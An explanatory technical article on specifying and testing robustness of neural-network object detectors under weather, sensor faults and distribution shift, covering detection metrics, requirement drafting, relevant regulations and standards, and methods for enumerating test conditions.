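# Robustness requirements for neural-network object detectors: specifying and testing performance under distribution shift, weather and sensor degradation

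## How detectors see, and what robustness means

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a rectangle marking where the object is, a label and a confidence score. Most current detectors are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of weights, numbers adjusted during training on example images. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, coastguards to find ships, and armed forces to find vehicles. Engineers use the word "target" for any object a detector is meant to find.

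Detectors often perform worse on images that differ from those they were trained on. A network trained on sunny streets may miss people in rain, at night or through a dirty lens. A robustness requirement is a testable statement of how well the detector must perform, under which conditions, and with what statistical confidence. Writing one, or judging whether a detector meets it, takes some knowledge of what the camera records and how the network turns pixels into bounding boxes.

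### From image to boxes

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector's output as a set of triples, each made up of a box (position, width and height), a class from a fixed list, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If "cyclist" is not on the list, the detector can only miss a cyclist or assign the cyclist to another class.

A computer represents a street photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layers of a convolutional network slide small filters across this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so the result is high where the pixels match the filter's pattern. Early filters respond to edges. Later layers combine the earlier results and respond to larger patterns, some of which look like parts of objects. These responses are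 called features. Because the same filter is applied at every position, a pedestrian further to the left produces the same features further to the left. Gammelli and colleagues point out that convolution has no such property for changes of size or rotation, which may be part of why a detector can detect a pedestrian anywhere in the frame but fail on one seen from an unusual height.

The detector next generates candidate boxes. Faster R-CNN, an influential design from 2015, typically places nine template boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at every position of the feature grid. A grid of 40 by 60 positions gives 21,600 candidates. For each one, the network predicts how likely it is to contain an object of any kind, along with four corrections that shift and resize the template to fit the object. A few hundred candidates go on to a second stage, which scores each one for every class and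 adjusts its box again.

Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. To remove the duplicates, non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the rest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) shows this with a simpler detector on a small artificial scene containing two drawn faces. Sixty windows scored above the threshold, and suppression cut them to two, one exactly on a face's centre and the other within a couple of pixels. In a crowd, the same rule can delete the box for a person who stands close behind another.

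In the last step, the detector discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Birchfield ran a pretrained Faster R-CNN on a photograph of two cats and two remote controls with the threshold at 0.7, and got four correct boxes, each scoring above 0.78. A lower threshold also let through a "couch" and a "bed", each scoring around 0.54 and covering most of the picture. Fog or blur can lower an object's score without reducing it to zero. If a pedestrian scores 0.8 on a clear day and 0.6 in fog, a threshold of 0.7 removes the pedestrian from the output in fog, even though the network still responded to something there.

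Someone also has to set the threshold before the detector is used. In the two-face demonstration, the threshold came from the scores of the scene being tested, which Birchfield calls "a form of cheating". *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, warns that no threshold setting guarantees a chosen level of performance on new data.

Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, relate every part of the image to every other part and output a fixed-size set of predictions without non-maximum suppression.

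The detector families have been converging. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most convolutional detectors still rely on non-maximum suppression, but their own one-stage design drops it. Its five sizes score between 0.409 and 0.575 in mean average precision, a summary score with a maximum of 1, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They also report that in earlier YOLO models, an object smaller than the spacing of the feature grid could fail to match any candidate box and so contribute nothing to training. A distant pedestrian can easily be that small.

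### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whether a box counts as correct depends on how well it overlaps the true box, which a person has usually drawn on the test image. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With an error of 20 pixels, it drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33.

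A common rule accepts a box if its IoU is at least 0.5. Under that rule, the first box is a hit. The second counts as both a false alarm and a missed pedestrian, though it would probably still have given a driver a useful warning. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists several other rules, including a maximum distance between the reported point and the true one. The same output can pass under one rule and fail under another, so a detection rate means little unless the rule is also given.

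Two ratios then summarise the count. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. If a test has 10 pedestrians and a detector reports 8 boxes, 6 of them correct and each on a different person, its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6. If it reports only 4 boxes in fog, all correct, its precision rises to 1.0, but it is plainly worse because its recall falls to 0.4.

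Lowering the threshold usually lets a detector find more people but also causes more false alarms. Target-recognition engineers call recall the probability of detection. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says it has little value on its own, because a system that declared a target at every pixel would score 100%.

### Visible and thermal images

A visible-light camera records the light that surfaces reflect, so it needs a source such as the sun, a street lamp or headlights. It captures colour, fine texture and sharp outlines.

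A thermal camera mainly records the radiation that all objects above absolute zero emit because of their temperature. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) notes that people often stand out strongly against natural backgrounds in thermal images. The wavelengths an object emits most strongly depend on its temperature. *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing* uses Planck's law to illustrate this: very hot objects emit mostly in the mid-wave infrared and cooler ones in the long-wave infrared. For a surface at 27 °C, emission peaks near 10 micrometres, roughly eighteen times the wavelength of green light. Because the target emits the radiation itself, a thermal camera works in complete darkness. According to *Admoab-DETR* (2026), thermal sensors can also pick out targets in smoke and glare.

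Emission is only part of what reaches the camera. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *T²exture*, write the radiation leaving an opaque, matt surface, at any one wavelength, as

$$S = e\,B(T) + (1 - e)\,E$$

Here B(T) is what a perfect emitter at temperature T would give off, and E is the radiation arriving from the surroundings. The emissivity e, between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface emits. Human skin has a high emissivity. Polished metal has a low one and behaves more like a mirror for the heat around it. (The formula leaves out the air in between, which absorbs little in the 8–12 micrometre band that most long-wave cameras use; fog changes that.)

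A thermal camera measures only the sum of the radiation a surface emits and the radiation it reflects. A warm, dull surface and a cooler, shiny one reflecting something hot can therefore give the same reading, so a boundary between two materials that is obvious in a photograph may be invisible in a thermal image. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of fine texture in thermal images to this ambiguity. Thermal images also lack colour, because an ordinary thermal camera records one number per pixel.

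The more serious loss comes when target and background are equally warm. Every thermal camera has a smallest temperature difference that it can distinguish from its own noise. *A Study on Presentation Attack Detection in Thermal Infrared* puts it at 30 to 130 thousandths of a degree for typical uncooled cameras and below 20 thousandths for cooled ones. These cameras are very sensitive, but a vehicle that has stood all night can come close to the temperature of the ground around it. d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, name cold, stationary vehicles as a difficulty for this reason, and add that the signal varies a lot with the weather and the sensor's calibration. Often only part of a target blends in. When the engine is bright but the bodywork matches the road, for example, even a human labeller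 cannot be sure where to draw the true bounding box.

Thermal cameras also have their own faults. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) lists fixed-pattern noise, grain from the heat-sensing elements, blur from the germanium lens, and automatic contrast stretching. When a hot engine enters the view, this stretching can make a person who looked bright in one frame look mid-grey in the next, even though their temperature hasn't changed.

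### Detection, recognition and identification

In general computer vision, "detection" covers both finding an object and naming its class. The field of target recognition divides this task into levels. Detection means finding that a target is present at some location, recognition usually means giving its category, such as truck or car, and identification means giving its exact model.

d’Acremont and colleagues scored the last two separately on infrared images of vehicles. If their network mistook one model of armoured car for another, the answer counted as a correct recognition and a wrong identification. Detection was outside their test, since the network received images already cropped around each vehicle. They did check what happens when the crop is off-centre, using simulated images. Their own network kept its identification score above 80% with the box displaced by up to 30% of its size,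 while the others managed that only up to 10%. A box that is good enough to count as a detection may therefore be too poor for the step after it.

Words such as "identify" have no fixed meaning across projects. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes one programme in which "identified" meant establishing that a person was carrying a large weapon and not timber or farm tools. For a system screening visitors at a gate, it could mean naming the person. A requirement that uses "identify" without defining it is close to untestable.

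### What robustness adds to accuracy

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe robustness as the ability to keep performance reliable, stable and consistent for specified inputs. The inputs need to be specified because a detector can be robust to rain but fail under motion blur.

Accuracy, unlike robustness, is how well a detector does on one given set of images. Suppose detector A finds 90% of pedestrians on clear days and 60% in rain, while detector B finds 50% and 48%. B is more robust because it loses only two percentage points in rain. But a buyer who asked only for small losses would wrongly choose B, since A finds more pedestrians even in rain.

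Reliability, in the engineer's sense, is the chance that equipment does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. It takes in power supplies and software crashes as well as the network. A detector could run for a year without a fault and miss pedestrians in every snowfall. (Confusingly, target-recognition engineers also use "report reliability" as a name for precision.)

Natural threats to robustness fall into three groups. The first is sensor degradation, the loss of image quality from the camera or its mounting, such as noise, blur, dirt or ageing. The second is weather and light, including fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness. The third is any other distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training images and those the detector processes in use, such as a new city, another season, a higher viewpoint or a different camera model. Gupta and Passerone group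 these threats differently, placing weather and lighting under distribution shift and changes of viewpoint with sensor damage. Strictly speaking, all three groups are distribution shifts, and a wet lens belongs to two of them. The division is useful mainly because the tests differ. Software can add blur to a clean image fairly convincingly, whereas testing for a new city requires pictures of that city. Deliberate attacks, in which someone alters a scene or an image to fool the network, are a separate problem with different tests.

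### Why training gives no guarantee

Training adjusts the network's weights to make one number small, the average error on the training images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a training image, y_i its true boxes and labels, f the network, and ℓ the loss, which grows as the predicted classes and boxes differ more from the true ones. If there are enough training images, the average error on new images from the same source should be similar to the training error. Engineers check this by testing the network on images held back from training. The formula covers only images from the training source. Two networks with the same average error on clear days may perform quite differently in snow, and minimizing the training error does not favor the better one.

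The averaging can hide poor performance even in conditions that the training images include. If 100 of 10,000 images show fog and the error is otherwise the same on every image, doubling the error on the foggy ones raises the average by 1%. Reducing the error on the other 9,900 by about 1% offsets that increase.

Birchfield shows how heavily a network can rely on a shortcut, using a deliberately rigged experiment in whole-image classification rather than detection. One network learned to tell cats from cars on ordinary pictures. A second learned from the same pictures, but with a small white square in the corner of every car image. On test images with the square in the same place, the second network scored 98.0% and the first 83.5%. Without the square, the second scored 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%, and the first scored 86.5%. The second network had learned to use the square as a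 very effective shortcut for lowering its training error. Anyone who tested both networks only on images with the square would have chosen the worse one. Real shortcuts are harder to spot, but a quirk of one camera or test site could have the same effect.

Some of what a network learns carries over to images unlike those it was trained on. In another of Birchfield's experiments, a network first trained on aeroplanes and cars, then adjusted with 15 pictures each of cats and trucks, reached 76.7% on the new pair, against 63.6% for a network trained on those 30 pictures alone. So a detector may well cope with rain even if its training images contained none. Neither the training error nor a test on dry days can show whether it will. *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats a measured probability of detection as the result of a controlled experiment, which predicts later performance only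 to the extent that later images resemble those in the test.

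## What a robustness requirement says, and which rules call for one

A test on dry days predicts performance on dry days, so a buyer who needs a detector to work in rain has to ask for rain in writing. A complete requirement has six parts:

- the function: what the detector must find, and where
- the measure: how testers count hits, misses and false alarms
- the level: the score the detector must reach
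- the conditions: the weather, light and camera states in which it must reach that score
- the confidence: how strong the statistical evidence must be
- the fallback: what the car, ship or aircraft does when conditions are outside the list

Published examples tend to leave some of these out.

### The crossing at 50 metres

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a car's camera. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under all the conditions in a named set. The first set describes a camera that is correctly mounted, clean and unscratched. The third adds light scratches on the lens, and the last combines every fault in a table of camera faults. Only the set changes from one requirement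 to the next, so each row of the table becomes a separate requirement that a detector can pass or fail.

A distance such as 50 metres normally comes from the vehicle's stopping distance. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives figures for an aircraft that detects No Entry signs while taxiing. Its top taxiing speed is 15.43 metres per second. A pilot who needs 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. The detector must work from 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. A faster aircraft would have to detect the sign from farther away, where it would cover fewer pixels.

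The crossing requirement is precise about the function and the conditions. But it has no tolerance for "correct position", no percentage and no confidence. Taken literally, it demands every pedestrian every time, and no test of finite length could show that. (In fairness, it illustrates a method in a short position paper. Nobody was going to sign a contract on it.)

### One statement or two

Shahbeigi and colleagues chose this form deliberately, because the guidance they build on lists performance and robustness requirements separately. That guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), is a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. AMLAS always calls for both kinds of requirement. One of its performance examples is to identify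 any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and one of its robustness examples is to perform as required across the defined range of lighting. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking, also separates the two.

Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that performance and robustness requirements are linked and should not be treated separately. The AMLAS examples support this. The 0.93 requirement specifies no conditions, so a supplier could meet it on sunny images, while the lighting requirement sets no figure. A tester needs both a figure and the conditions in which it applies. Combining them also stops a buyer from choosing a weak detector only because its performance drops little in rain, since a minimum detection rate in rain would rule it out.

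This approach makes the specification longer, since every set of conditions gets its own requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave deciding which sets matter most to future work. Two separate statements can also serve the same purpose if the second refers back to the first. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do this for a stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and their robustness requirement is the same figure across a table of conditions covering rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

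So the disagreement is partly about layout, but the joint form has an advantage when conditions call for different performance levels. A single level for all weather is likely to be too easy to meet in sunshine or unachievable in thick fog.

### Making "robust to weather" testable

Suppose a contract states only that "the detector shall be robust to weather". One tester drives around in drizzle and checks that the detector still finds most people. Another adds simulated fog to a thousand clear-weather photographs and measures the drop in average precision. Both have followed the contract, but they may well disagree about whether the detector passes.

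Adding numbers to a requirement helps less than one might expect. Paterson and colleagues derive three safety requirements from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which might be set by comparison with a careful human driver. The detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame. The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

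Two testers could still disagree about whether a detector meets the first requirement. A detector that sees 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never sees the twentieth scores 95% and passes if the tester pools the frames from all signs, but it fails if the tester calculates the percentage for each sign. The second requirement is less strict than it looks, because a detector processing 30 frames per second could report a phantom stop sign about every three seconds and nearly comply. Whether these false reports matter depends on how the rest of the car's software filters them.

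The table of conditions has a similar problem. It grades rain and fog as none, low, medium or high, without physical units, so two testers may grade the same fog differently. Its six features can be combined in 1,728 ways, and the testers would also have to agree whether the detector must pass in every combination or only as each feature varies on its own.

The version below fills in all six parts for pedestrians at a crossing. The numbers are invented to show the form.

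| Part | Wording | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Function | When the car is 50 m from a marked crossing, report every person on the crossing or within 2 m of it who is at least half visible. | Whether someone hidden behind a van counts as a miss |
| Measure | Use the first image taken at 50 m or less. A person counts as found if a box scores above a threshold chosen before the test and has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. | How to count repeated frames, and whether the supplier may tune the threshold afterwards |
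| Level | Find at least 95% of people, with at most one false box per 1,000 images. | How far the supplier may trade misses against false alarms |
| Conditions | Meet the level separately in dry daylight, in daylight fog with visibility of 100 to 200 m, and in daylight rain of 4 to 10 mm per hour. | What "fog" means, and whether good results in sunshine can offset bad ones in fog |
| Confidence | Show each figure with 95% statistical confidence, on real images from the production camera. | How large the test must be, and whether software fog is acceptable |
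| Fallback | In all other conditions, including darkness, warn the driver and limit the car to 20 km/h. | What happens at night |

The confidence row matters more than it seems to, because a detector can get a perfect score on a small test by chance. One that misses 14% of pedestrians has about a one-in-twenty chance of detecting all of the first 20. A perfect score on 20 people is therefore far from enough to show a detection rate of 95%.

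The wording could keep getting longer to settle questions such as whether a child on a scooter counts, or whether a wet road counts as dry once the rain has stopped. At some point it's easier for both sides to agree on a set of test images and the rules for collecting and labelling them.

The conditions row describes the world in which the detector must work, regardless of what its training images contained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's declared operating conditions, but a rare European sign is within them even if only a few training images show it. A requirement written this way therefore counts a missed rare European sign against the supplier, but not a missed Chinese one.

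Hodge and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the declared conditions. The fallback therefore depends on the car detecting that it has left those conditions. A light sensor can detect darkness, but distinguishing 90 metres of visibility from 110 is much harder.

### What the rules demand

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on the subject. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no numerical threshold. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to cover robustness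 as well. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis intended to help the bodies now writing the technical standards, concludes that the article requires resilience against performance disruptions.

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed it, partly because the standards were late. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These would probably include a roadside detector that holds the traffic lights while people are still crossing. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it will apply from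 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Many detectors fall outside Article 15. Section B of Annex I covers products that keep their own regulators, including those under aviation security and vehicle approval rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few articles apply to these products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for the sector. For machinery, such as a driverless forklift that brakes for people, those rules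 must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ship detector sold to both a navy and a port operator would presumably not be exempt when the port used it, but Article 15 would apply to the port's use only if that use counted as high-risk.

For cars, engineers use ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, as when a working camera sends a clear image and the detector still misses a pedestrian against low sun. Manufacturers must test the conditions known to trigger such failures, search for unknown ones, and set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard does not specify a required detection rate. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that existing frameworks, including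 ISO 21448, recognise the importance of robustness but offer no systematic way to find the full range of degraded conditions.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys ways to assess robustness by statistics, mathematical proof and trials. Part 2, from 2023, covers the proofs, which can show that a network's output stays stable for every input within a defined range. The series can help users choose a measure, but they set the required level and the range themselves.

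**Aircraft.** European aviation rules are still in draft. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. The agency's earlier guidance is a concept paper, whose second issue came out on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). ED-324, the industry standard for aircraft equipment with machine learning, has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

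Aviation has numerical safety limits, but they don't extend to the neural network. Regulators cap the average probability of each kind of failure according to how severe its effects would be, and engineers divide that allowance among the parts of the aircraft. In conventional aircraft, only hardware gets a share. The guidelines for software deliberately omit failure probabilities and call for a rigorous development process instead. That works poorly for a detector, which can miss signs even when every line of code is correct. Pai finds that current guidance on machine learning does not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety objective, or which metrics and values to use.

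Pai's own method starts with the failure probability allowed for the whole system. In the taxiing example, losing the alert counts as a minor failure because the pilot is also looking for the signs, and the allowed probability is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An analysis of the system's parts allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Pai assumes there are two signs on an average flight, which makes the limit 2 in 10,000 per sign. The component processes 12 images before it must give a result.

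If one detection were enough and misses in different images were independent, a detector could miss 49% of images and still meet the target, since 0.49 to the 12th power is about 0.0002. But misses are not independent in fog, which can hide the sign in every image of an approach. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is in fog thick enough to hide the sign from the network in all 12 images. The component then misses at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the allowance, however well it works in clear air. A per-image rate is therefore of little use without a statement of the conditions.

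The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, to show that they function as anticipated in realistic operational environments. It also has something close to a fallback clause, under which a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints must end it or ask the operator for further input. The directive sets no minimum detection probability and lists no weather conditions. The department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems leaves performance levels to each programme.

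### Can anyone specify a learned function?

Developers use machine learning to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Paterson and colleagues describe this as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data. A sceptic might conclude that all these rules ask for something impossible, because engineers would have programmed the function if they could specify it.

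The reply is that a requirement can limit the results without describing how the network reaches them. In one example from the AMLAS guidance, every box must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Anyone can check that with a ruler. Pai's definition of failure puts the idea in general form:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

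Here x is a possible input image, Pr(x) is how often it occurs in use, and 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network f gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one. To estimate the sum, testers need correct answers for a representative sample of images, not a rule that gives the correct answer for every image. A requirement can set an upper limit on the sum.

The same formula shows why a requirement needs to state the test conditions along with the limit. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog. If 5% of the pedestrians in a test appear in fog, it misses about 2% overall. If 30% do, the same detector misses 6.7%.

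The AMLAS guidance points out that treating the training data as the specification leaves rare events, such as accidents, without a concrete requirement. For example, a developer can't tell from three pictures of children in snow how often the detector must find children in snow. Some developers prefer this approach, and the guidance acknowledges its appeal.

The labels treated as "correct answers" still depend on human judgement. The AMLAS guidance cites a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when its developers switched from labels chosen by a majority vote of three eye specialists to labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication. The labelling instructions for a pedestrian detector similarly affect what counts as correct, such as whether a box should include a rucksack, so they belong with the requirement.

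The objection is stronger for inputs. Limits on bounding boxes and miss rates are fairly easy to write, but nobody can list everything that might happen on an open road. The AMLAS guidance itself describes a complete set of safety requirements for such settings as very hard to formalise. A requirement covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. In other conditions, the fallback helps only if the system detects that the fallback is needed.

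## Listing the conditions the detector must withstand

A methodical list of conditions will still have gaps, but fewer than an improvised one. The method has five steps:

1. List the factors that can change the image, such as fog, low sun or a scratched lens.
2. Give each factor a few distinct states or a range that a tester can measure.
3. Mark the factors that depend on each other, such as snow and air temperature.
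4. Remove combinations that cannot occur, such as falling snow at 20 °C.
5. Rank the remaining combinations, because there will be far too many to test.

### Two traditions

Vehicle engineers call the declared conditions in which an automated vehicle has to work properly its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), a British specification, divides an ODD into scenery, such as roads and tunnels; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, meaning traffic and the vehicle itself. A supplier who promises to handle a broad category promises to handle everything in it. "Particulates", for example, includes fog, smoke, sand and volcanic ash.

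BSI withdrew that document in March 2025. ISO (2023) had already published ISO 34503, an international standard for specifying an ODD. ASAM (2025), an automotive standards body, has since released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for writing ODDs. The vocabulary is still unsettled. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames ambiguous definitions for many misunderstandings. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a Volkswagen engineering manager told a 2026 seminar that the industry is not always clear about the term "ODD". A buyer is therefore safer listing the conditions than relying on the term.

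Target recognition research started from the sensor and the target. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes the conditions for MSTAR, a US programme on recognising ground vehicles in radar images, including viewing angle, partial concealment, moving parts in different positions, and differences between vehicles of the same type. *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* (Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon, 2007) groups such conditions into sensor, environment, target, and algorithm training.

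Researchers in radar target recognition call test conditions "standard" if they resemble the training images and "extended" if they clearly differ. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, the training images come from a radar looking down at 17°. The standard test uses images taken at 15°, and the extended tests include 30° and 45°. An earlier survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), found that published methods averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. Both angles count as extended, so readers can't tell much from the word alone about how hard a test is.

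If the standard conditions are whatever the training set covers, they differ between detectors, and a supplier can make 45° a standard condition by adding 45° images to the set. An operational design domain (ODD) is the same for every detector a buyer compares. A requirement should therefore use the ODD approach, and extended sets are more useful for finding out where a particular detector fails.

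The target-recognition lists cover conditions that road ODDs tend to neglect, particularly the state of the target. Road ODDs also include little about the camera itself. ISO covers conditions inside the vehicle in an informative annex, and none of BSI's three categories covers a scratched lens.

### A table of camera faults

The crossing requirement written by Shahbeigi and colleagues refers to a table of camera faults, which they built from an earlier catalogue of 30. They kept the faults that alter the brightness or position of pixels and dropped those that only slow the camera or lose frames, leaving 22 faults in five groups.

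| Group | Examples | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | Misaligned sensor, impure lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, dirt inside the camera | 36 |
| Usage | Displaced camera, scratched or blocked lens | 108 |
| Environment | Saturated sensor, extreme temperature, low light | 12 |
| System interaction | Windscreen distortion, faulty power supply | 24 |

Fourteen of the faults have two states, normal and faulty. The other eight have three states, usually normal, low and high. The first group contains three two-state faults and two three-state faults, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 situations.

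The usage group would have 144 situations if every combination were possible. The table links three pairs of faults in this group: impacts with a displaced camera, changes in the vehicle's dynamic settings with a displaced camera, and scratches with obstructions. The published total of 108 matches enforcing only the first link, which deletes every situation where an impact leaves the camera in place. Enforcing all three would leave 70. But a lens can easily be scratched without being obstructed, and the published grid includes that case. Deleting a combination is justified only if it cannot occur, because faults that often occur together still need to be tested separately.

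The states need more care to define than the groups. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that a "low" scratch is one the network can tolerate and a "high" scratch is one that impairs detection. Under that definition, every detector passes with low scratches and fails with high ones. Defining the states by the scratch's width, or by the share of the lens it covers, would give a tester something to check.

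The table also leaves out reflections that create ghost objects, and its expert judgements are only illustrative. Lost frames can delay a car's first detection of a pedestrian even though they don't degrade any single image, so a buyer needs to cover them elsewhere in the specification.

### Too many combinations

If each group stays separate, the table produces 252 situations. That is a manageable number, but no test would then combine a scratched lens, from the usage group, with a saturated sensor, from the environment group. Low sun on a scratched lens is an ordinary event. Crossing all five groups gives

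$$72 \times 36 \times 108 \times 12 \times 24 = 80{,}621{,}568$$

or about 80.6 million situations, before adding any fog, rain or pedestrians. An engineer who could set up one situation per hour would need about 9,200 years. Removing impossible combinations has helped surprisingly little, since the full total without any deletions is 107.5 million.

Many test sets avoid the problem by changing one condition at a time. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images, does this in each of its extended settings. One setting trains a network on targets seen from a 60° range of directions and tests it on targets seen from all other directions.

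Some evidence suggests that combinations of conditions matter. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation, and found that performance dropped when bad weather coincided with a partly hidden sign. They also calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. In rain, the detector must therefore find the sign from about twice as far away, using a poorer image.

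Pairwise coverage shrinks the test set by including every pair of states at least once. The 22 faults have 1,288 such pairs, and a single test covers 231 of them, so a well-chosen set needs only a few dozen tests. It can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a scratched lens, low sun and a pedestrian in dark clothes.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) raises a different objection, that combinatorial methods include common and rare conditions in similar numbers, so their results do not show how often a system will fail in use. For example, half the tests might have fog, and the previous section showed how strongly that share affects the overall miss rate. The objection matters much less when a requirement sets a separate performance level for each condition, because the share of fog tests no longer affects whether the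 detector passes.

**Ranking by risk.** Engineers can instead test the most dangerous situations first, judging each by how often it occurs, how badly the detector is likely to perform and how much harm a miss would cause. The detector's likely performance is the hardest of these to judge. *ATR performance modeling concepts* (Ross, Baker and colleagues, 2016) describes models that take the operating conditions as input and return the probabilities of a recogniser's outputs, but notes that an existing model rarely fits a new need.

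Expert opinion is a risky substitute. Blackburn, Ross and colleagues (2011) point out in *Derived operating conditions for classifier performance understanding* that people do not intuitively appreciate what makes classification difficult for a computer. A fault that looks harmless may therefore be ranked last and never tested. Testing each fault alone before ranking reduces this risk and takes only 30 tests for the 22 faults, though it won't reveal faults that are worse in combination.

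Wiesbrock proposes drawing test cases at random from a probability model of the operational design domain. The modeller divides each factor into classes, ideally until the failure rate is about the same throughout each class, then enters the frequency of every class and describes how the factors depend on each other. An algorithm uses this information to calculate the probability of every combination of classes. Dependencies can change these probabilities substantially. For example, if fog occurs in 4% of hours and darkness in 50%, the two would coincide in 2% of hours if they were independent, but in 3% if three-quarters of the foggy hours were dark.

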